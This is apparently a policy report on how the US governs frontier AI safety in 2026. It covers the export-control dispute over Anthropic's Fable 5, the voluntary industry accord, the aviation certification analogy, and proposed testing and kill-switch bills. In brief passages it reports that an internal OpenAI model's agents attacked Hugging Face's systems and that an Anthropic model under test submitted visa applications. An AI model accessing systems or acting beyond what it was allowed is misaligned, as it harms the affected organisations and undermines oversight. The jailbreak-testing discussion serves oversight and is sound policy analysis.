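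Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's staff, the US government, AISI and several private organizations together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A developer could reasonably conclude that cooperating with a federal review offers no protection from a sudden order afterward.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. On June 30, he wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Anthropic began restoring access on July 1, after a dispute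 that had lasted 18 days.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts." It also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything new.

### Licensing without a law, or too little action

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now controls the release of frontier models without explicit authority from Congress. In the paper, Adam Conner calls the federal framework "'voluntary' in name only." He argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does: it sets a secret standard, helps choose who gets a model early, and has shown what can happen to a company that displeases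 it.

His best evidence is OpenAI's conduct. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to the government's request for a limited release of GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI clearly complied with a request it disliked, but that does not show it did so for fear of export controls. A company may have many other reasons to want good relations with the government, and the White House denied that its approval was necessary.

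Under a true licensing system, the law forbids a company to sell its product until an authority approves it, and normally sets out what the company has to show and how it can appeal a denial. Frontier developers in the United States can still release a model without asking for approval. But the developers Conner is concerned about also lack a licensee's protections, because they have no published criteria to meet and don't know what would happen if they refused.

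Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he worries that a president could use such power to punish a critic or favor a friendly company. He points to the Defense Department's separate legal fight with Anthropic. He wants Congress to consider a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The complaint also comes from outside the left. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime."

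Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly made a different complaint in an August 3 letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They cited the attack on Hugging Face and wrote that the government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge." They also criticized the order against Anthropic, arguing that even a justified intervention can do harm when companies can't predict the standards or the process. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* summarized their view that the administration alternates between passivity and overstepping. Finishing the framework earlier would not have addressed the complaint about passivity, because the framework covers models close to release and the attack came from an internal test.

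The senators worried mainly that sudden restrictions like the order against Anthropic would drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that a Chinese AI company's stock price roughly doubled after the suspension, but one company's shares can rise for many reasons. They also noted that Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model to investigate the attack, and suggested that American developers may be overcorrecting because the government's process is opaque. That is doubtful in Anthropic's case, because the company said on the day it received the order that many users had already complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad.

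In their letter, the senators asked which officials decide, under which laws, and how a company can present technical evidence or appeal. They also asked how the government tells an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and under what authority officials negotiate changes to a model while its developer faces export controls, which fairly describes the 18 days in June. None of the offices they wrote to immediately responded to CyberScoop's request for comment. Like Conner, the senators wanted Congress to put a process into law.

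The administration defends its approach as a way to get security without regulation. "We refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation," Trump wrote in the order, and he made it federal policy to work "collaboratively with the private sector." The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) adds the aim of keeping the United States "the global leader in AI innovation." This defense of the review itself is coherent, because a voluntary system can start at once, change as quickly as the models do, and avoid the delays that a short-staffed agency would cause if it had to approve every release. But it does not explain the letter to Anthropic, which was neither collaborative nor voluntary.

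Some critics also object to who is in charge. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Fortune that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned," not inside the national security apparatus. Cantwell, by contrast, suggested at the hearing that people shouldn't fear the involvement of national security organizations.

### The September accord and its deadlines

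After the summer's incidents, the administration turned to how companies control their own models. On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026) reports that Trump described the accord as morally binding. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

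On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's new term for AI. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

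The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
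| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The controls address a danger that a review before release can miss. One purpose is to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's agents accessed Hugging Face's systems in this way. If the controls cover models still in training or testing, they could do more to prevent such accidents than 30 days of government access to a finished product.

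The commitments are weaker than their deadlines suggest. They are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The minimum standards are internal, so each company may end up with its own, and the board committee's meeting is only an aim. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so breaking a public promise could have legal consequences. Such a case would be easier to bring over a missed deadline than over a poor safety control.

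### How much of Cantwell's demand this meets

The June order partly meets Cantwell's request. Federal security experts can examine leading closed models before public release, using tests the government designed. Companies have cooperated even though the law doesn't require it. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, and Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The order gives the federal government a larger role than merely being "involved," the word Cantwell used at the hearing.

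The first shortcoming is that no developer has to submit a model. The order sets no penalty for declining, so the government would have to rely on persuasion or on a power meant for something else, as it did with Anthropic. That pressure works best on large American companies that want federal contracts and goodwill, and poorly on foreign developers or companies willing to risk going to market first.

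The review also has no published standard, so developers can't prepare for it and Congress can't tell whether officials apply the standard evenly. Cantwell objects to self-certification because the public has to trust a company's word that its model is safe. Under the secret framework, the public would have to trust the government's word instead, and might not learn that a review had taken place.

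The June order largely omits the expertise Cantwell most wanted. She named the National Laboratories and the government's specialists in biological and nuclear weapons, but Trump focused the review on hacking and gave the NSA the central role. The accord is even further from her position because it relies on auditors that the companies hire themselves.

These arrangements could also end quickly. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. A future president could also rescind the June order, and the companies could abandon the accord without breaking any law written for it.

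## Self-certification, private verifiers and the lesson from aviation

Under the June order a developer decides whether to submit a model for review, and under the September accord it picks its own auditor. To create a binding system, Congress would have to choose who judges whether a frontier model is safe enough: the developer, a private body that checks the developer's work, or the government.

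| | The developer certifies itself | A private body verifies | The government tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The developer, unless a law sets one | An agency, the industry or the verifier | An agency, under powers from Congress |
| Who sees the model | The developer's staff | The verifier, as far as a law or contract allows | Government testers, as far as a law or agreement allows |
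| Who pays | The developer | Usually the developer | Taxpayers, or developers through fees |
| Who answers for a mistake | The developer | The developer, and the verifier if it can lose a license or face a lawsuit | The developer, and officials who answer to Congress and the president |

People harmed by a model would have little chance of successfully suing the government over a bad test. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Varig Airlines* that victims could not sue over the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) allegedly careless certification of aircraft, because the law protects an agency's choice of how closely to check. A federal AI tester would probably have the same protection.

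Self-certification can work when the government sets the standard. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety rules, and no agency approves a new car before it goes on sale. The government tests some cars afterward and can order recalls. Ramzanali told Cantwell that the country doesn't accept paperwork as the answer to massive safety concerns in any other domain, but cars are at least a partial exception. However, federal law has no equivalent of a crash-test standard for AI models, and nobody can recall an open-weight model.

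### Whose proposal Cantwell meant

In the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, Cantwell attributed the self-certification idea to "some people" without naming them. She said Ramzanali's testimony showed the need for regulation instead, but in his written testimony he criticized voluntary testing, not a certification scheme. None of the main public proposals that month used the term "self-certification", so it is unclear whose idea she was criticizing.

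The plan closest in time was for an industry watchdog. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that most American brokerage firms must join. A federal agency supervises FINRA, which writes rules for its members, examines them and fines them. A week before the hearing, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, officials circulated a draft order to create one, but the effort stalled.

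Under that plan, an industry body would judge each company, which is self-regulation rather than self-certification. Cantwell may have used "self-certification" loosely to describe it. She may also have meant the administration's voluntary review, since a developer that declines to take part relies only on its own judgment.

The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a memo calling for independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Anthropic's June proposal would also let the government block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk, Quartz (2026) reports. The proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations whose developers earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

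Developers were still judging their own models under safety frameworks they had written. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the watchdog group The Midas Project, describes OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk, which under its framework should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behavior. The company's safety report announced the safeguards in the introduction but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI defended itself by pointing to the framework's wording.

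The Midas Project campaigns against lax practice, but its example comes from OpenAI's own report. The example shows that self-certification has a weakness even when the company acts in good faith, because it decides what the standard it has to meet means.

### How the FAA delegates certification

"It certainly hasn't worked out in aviation," Cantwell said of self-certification. She added that the technology was advancing too fast and that even in aviation people were still trying to understand how hardware and software interact. She did not name an aircraft, but her description fits the 737 MAX, which Boeing assembles in her state.

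An airliner's design needs a type certificate, the factory needs a production certificate and each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. The FAA writes the standards and issues the certificates. Federal law lets the agency delegate much of the examination and testing to qualified private individuals. The FAA has done so for decades because it has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner.

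Since 2009, Boeing has had a unit of its own employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, but they act for the government when they find that a part meets the rules. The FAA decides which findings to delegate. At the time of the MAX crashes, about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit, and an FAA office of roughly 45 oversaw them. Boeing therefore did much of the work of certifying the MAX under delegated authority, and the FAA approved the result.

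### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The MAX's engines are larger and mounted farther forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in steep climbs. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two.

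Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" failure, two steps below "catastrophic," because it assumed pilots would recognize and correct it within seconds. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees in the original design to 2.5 degrees in the final one. Some of the FAA's test pilots knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who set training requirements did not. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS.

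A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

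The FAA also made serious mistakes. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The agency itself, not a company employee with delegated authority, decided to leave the aircraft flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months later.

Reviewers disagreed about how much to blame delegation. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Three months later, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary called delegation appropriate and effective, and recommended improving it.

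### The reform law of 2020

In June 2020 Cantwell, then the Commerce Committee's ranking member, introduced a reform bill with its Republican chairman, Roger Wicker. She helped negotiate the final version with the House, and Congress passed it that December as the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It made several changes:

- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings that depend on them.
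- The FAA approves the individual engineers who act for it inside a company and assigns advisers to them. Managers who interfere with those engineers face fines.
- A manufacturer must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as those that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot.
- Manufacturers must adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing hazards, and their employees gained whistleblower protection.
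- An independent panel had to examine the companies' delegated units and their safety culture.

Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA had already taken back some authority in 2019, when it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. It began returning part of that work only in September 2025.

The results are mixed. In February 2024, the expert panel found that Boeing's reorganization of its unit had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against its engineers but had not eliminated them. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Legislation to Strengthen FAA’s Safety Management System* describes Cantwell's 2026 bill for an independent panel to review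 how the FAA itself manages safety. The bill copies the 2020 law's panel, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases.

### How far the comparison holds

The FAA could delegate certification because it had a legal standard to apply and a certificate to grant or refuse, and neither exists for AI. A developer that declares its model safe has no delegated government authority that an agency could narrow or withdraw. In one way, this helps Cantwell's argument. Boeing's engineers worked to federal rules under federal supervision, and two aircraft still crashed, so an AI developer's assurance deserves even less trust without such rules behind it.

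But the MAX is weaker evidence that federal agencies should do the testing themselves. The FAA was in charge and missed the danger, partly because Boeing hadn't told the right people about a change. A federal AI tester would also depend on the developer to disclose what a model can do, which tools it uses and what has changed since the last test. The duty to disclose may be the provision of the 2020 law that would apply best to AI, and it would help whoever does the testing.

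Aviation also has a safety target that engineers can check by calculation. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers estimate this rate by combining the failure rates of individual parts. Model testers have no comparable method. If a model never succeeds at a task in n runs, its true success rate could still be about 3/n, so testers would need about three billion runs of a single task to support a claim as strong as aviation's.

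Delegation also has a much better overall record than the MAX suggests. From February 2009 to January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person, and manufacturers did delegated certification work throughout that period. Many other things made flying safer, including pilot training and open accident investigations. Still, the record shows that company engineers can do much of the checking in a very safe industry if a capable regulator makes the final decision.

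### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

A week before the hearing, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues from both parties. The bill would license private independent verification organizations to assess the largest developers, instead of having federal staff test models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers based on money over the previous 36 months. Each tier has its own duties and those of the tiers below it.

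| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
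| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organization |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. The verification organization has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's overall handling of risk are good enough. Its assessment covers models the company uses only internally, such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

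A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the organizations. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding and submit its methods for approval. An organization could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act.

The developer must give its verifier timely access to staff, systems, unredacted records and any other information the verifier reasonably needs. The verifier reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The developer publishes a redacted copy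 within 30 days of receiving the report. Officials who think it has removed too much can ask the under secretary to review the redactions.

A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation, including failing to hire a verifier, withholding access or misleading the government in its response to a report. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, although the under secretary could issue rules on when corrective action is mandatory. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The FRONTIER Act comes close to what the group wants, but it only requires someone to judge whether the practices are adequate. In its August blueprint, ARI (2026) proposed federal minimum standards that define adequacy, with independent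 checks on compliance.

The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects $100 billion in benefits from a model and sees a 1 percent chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. A less useful model that is equally dangerous might fail. Aviation regulators don't allow a more profitable airliner a higher risk of crashing. Two honest verifiers could also reach very different estimates of the benefits.

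A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding, and the developer could challenge either in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. This is the kind of published procedure that Anthropic lacked in June. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as a "present or impending" one, and its definition of catastrophic risk already covers any foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties, so courts would have to decide how much the word "imminent" limits the secretary's power.

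The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few organizations could afford to assess a product that might cause a billion dollars of damage, but it leaves the loss of a license as the main penalty for careless work.

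Verification would also start slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable organization got its license, developers would have up to a year to hire one. Even if that license came on the day the rules were due, the first required report could arrive two years after the bill became law. If no organization qualified, the requirement would never take effect.

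The bill does not require anyone outside the company to test each model before release, and its verification provisions give no testing role to CAISI or the National Laboratories. The under secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the threshold.

### OpenAI's blueprint and Cruz's judges

OpenAI's June plan combined private checks with government tests. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with safety requirements. CAISI's evaluations before release would be compulsory, but the findings would be advisory, and developers would have to publish them along with their responses. Organizations certified by CAISI would carry out periodic technical assessments and send it the results. The first priorities for these assessments would include internal use of powerful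 models, security, and progress toward AI that improves itself.

OpenAI's plan would give Cantwell the compulsory federal testing that the FRONTIER Act does not offer. But under the plan, a developer that received an alarming report could publish it, explain its disagreement and release the model. The FRONTIER Act gives the commerce secretary emergency power to stop the release.

OpenAI later asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before adjourning. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objects that well-funded laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. Spending thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem, because most small companies would fall below them.

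Senator Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chairman, wants a federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He has also spoken of a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, Roll Call reports. That phrase could describe licensed verifiers, a FINRA-style body or an expert panel. It leaves open who would appoint and pay the judges, and whether developers would have to obey them. Cantwell could accept some versions, since "independent" at least rules out a company judging itself.

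### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn, two developers gave outsiders access without waiting for a law to require it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

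OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

People who work inside a company for months can see what a short review misses. The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had only six days. An evaluator who had been inside OpenAI since May might have noticed the first warnings, if the agreed scope included OpenAI's internal tests.

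Anthropic compared its arrangement to the resident examiners at large banks. Those examiners, however, are government employees with legal powers, and the bank can't remove them. Evaluators working under a private agreement have only the access the company grants. If Anthropic or OpenAI ended such an agreement after a critical report, the public would learn something from that decision, but no law on frontier testing would prevent it.

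### Conflicts of interest, speed, skill and secrecy

A developer loses sales when it delays a model, so its staff are under pressure to find the model safe. Outside verifiers face similar pressure if they want the developer to hire them again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Pollution auditors chosen and paid by factories systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

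The FRONTIER Act has some protections against this, including funding disclosures and direct reports to the government, but it lets the developer choose its verifier. The under secretary could instead assign verifiers and pay them from fees. That would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, because judging a safety framework takes more interpretation than measuring smoke and few organizations have the skill. METR already works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Obernolte and Trahan evidently expected a shortage, since their bill calls for an annual federal report on whether enough verifiers exist and how independent they are.

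An industry-run regulator would bring technical skill quickly, but its members would share an interest in lenient rules. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that such bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, is more favorable to self-regulation. It calls the September accord a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions open.

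Government testers have no product to sell, but they face other pressures. The White House, for example, removed CAISI's director after four days. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that even CAISI's work is not independent of industry influence. It calls for research capacity outside both the companies and the intelligence agencies to examine issues such as privacy as well as national security.

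Developers can test faster than outsiders because their engineers can examine a model during training and fix a flaw the same day. This is the best argument for leaving them most of the routine work. Certifying a new type of aircraft usually takes five to nine years, which even aviation regulators consider slow. In October 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for faster approvals, citing foreign competition (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). AI developers release models every few months and could not wait that long. Private verifiers who already work inside a company could begin before a model is finished, and under the FRONTIER Act a release would not have to wait for their report.

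No single group has all the necessary skills. Developers know their own models best. The case for government testers is strongest where the answers are secret, as with nuclear weapons, and the case for private verifiers is strongest where the work mainly requires long access to a company's records and staff.

A federal agency may classify its findings, as the administration has done with its hacking benchmarks. Private evaluators can publish more, but OpenAI and Anthropic have a say in what their evaluators leave out. The FRONTIER Act would exempt reports held by the government from freedom-of-information requests, but a public official could overrule a company that tried to hide too much, under the bill's procedure for disputed redactions. Neither company's private agreement provides for this.

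## Bills that would make testing mandatory, and the case against them

The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private verifiers. Several senators wanted a law that would send frontier models to government testers, or at least let the government stop a dangerous release. None of their proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

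Three Senate proposals show how much such a law could vary:

| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Warner's July bill | Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that do well, or could be modified to do well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health | Those with the most advanced capabilities |
| Who tests | Energy Department | NSA | In dispute |
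| Access before release | No fixed period | At least 21 days | Not made public |
| Power to stop a release | Only if the developer does not take part | None once the developer has given access | Government could block unsafe models; developer could go to court |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day | Not made public |
| Status in December 2026 | Not passed | Not passed | Not passed; talks stalled in September |

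### The Energy Department as tester

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced their bill ten months before Cantwell's hearing. It comes closest to what she asked for, because it would put the Energy Department, which owns the National Laboratories, in charge. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the department 90 days to set up a program of classified tests. The testers would have to attack a model's safeguards at least as skillfully as real criminals or spies might.

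Developers would have to take part. If the department asked, they would also have to hand over what it needed for the program, which could include a model's code, training data and parameters. Anyone who deployed a covered model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

However, the bill does not set a standard that models must meet before release. The department would give the developer a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, but a company that had cooperated could release its model even after an alarming report. Within 360 days, the department would use the results to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including possible licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

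The bill requires developers to take part even if they have only taken steps toward a training run. The requirement might therefore have applied to a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI never meant to release. A company could still object that the bill covers only systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce."

Some of the bill's other provisions would cause problems in practice:

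- The computing threshold is hard to change. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, those models will escape the law until Congress acts.
- The tests would have to estimate the likelihood of many kinds of harm, including a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Nuclear weapons scientists have no special knowledge of those subjects, and no test of a model before release could measure them well.
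- The bill provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out.

Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill, and its president, Brad Carson, called it "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails." Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote a year after introducing the bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A much broader draft from the office of another Republican, Sen. Marsha Blackburn, includes an evaluation program with the same name and the same obligation to participate.

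### Warner's two bills

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, introduced his first bill on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its parameters and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release.

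A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would develop a method for deciding which capabilities put a model in that category. NIST, the Commerce Department, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each choose at least one member, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, some of them from AI companies. Cantwell wanted the National Laboratories to be central to testing, but this bill would give them a minor role. The Energy Department, which oversees the laboratories, has no guaranteed seat on the board and would have to pay to use the NSA's testing facility.

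The bill is closer to Ramzanali's idea of testing as early warning. Operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that supply their software, could use the NSA's facility to see how a new model affects their systems before its public release. The NSA would also give developers nonbinding guidance on hacking, weapons design and foreign surveillance. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that developers could release a model before the tests finish, and that the bill has no procedure for settling disagreements over the results.

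Parts of the text need more work. The duty to give access has no starting date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. The Board would not have to meet until 120 days later, and in the meantime developers would have to guess which models counted. The bill also requires the NSA to use computing resources provided under President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force.

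Warner introduced the bill alone, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) reports that he had made AI a defining issue of his reelection campaign.

On September 29, the day Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord, Warner tried to get a different bill through the Senate. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board and provide 45 days' access to a model. The extra time would help with long hacking tasks. If each attempt takes seven hours, testers need about 42 copies of a model running at once to finish 3,000 attempts in 21 days, but only about 20 to finish them in 45 days.

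Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if one senator objects, and Ted Cruz objected. The outcome therefore shows little about how many senators would have voted for the bill. Warner said he would keep pushing it, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

### The Senate negotiations and the House plans

Cruz had been working on his own bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They did not publish the text, but Reuters reported the main terms, citing two Senate aides and two other people. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the Reuters story.

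The draft would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to build their products in a way meant to prevent catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, which neither Warner's July bill nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would allow. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz described the aim as dealing with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. A bill limited to those threats would not cover the hacking that had prompted much of the debate.

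The talks briefly looked promising. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill within about a week. Cantwell had already aired her concerns on X, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). By the end of the month the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that a committee vote "would have to be during a lame duck," the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

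Any bill also needs the president's signature, unless two-thirds of each house votes to override a veto. Trump remained opposed to regulation in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

In November, House members were considering two plans, one of them based on the FRONTIER Act of July. Neither had become law by early December.

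The AI Kill Switch Act deals with emergencies instead of testing. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It had not become law either. A shutdown order could help when testers had missed a danger, but the developer could not shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

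### Delay and lost ground to China

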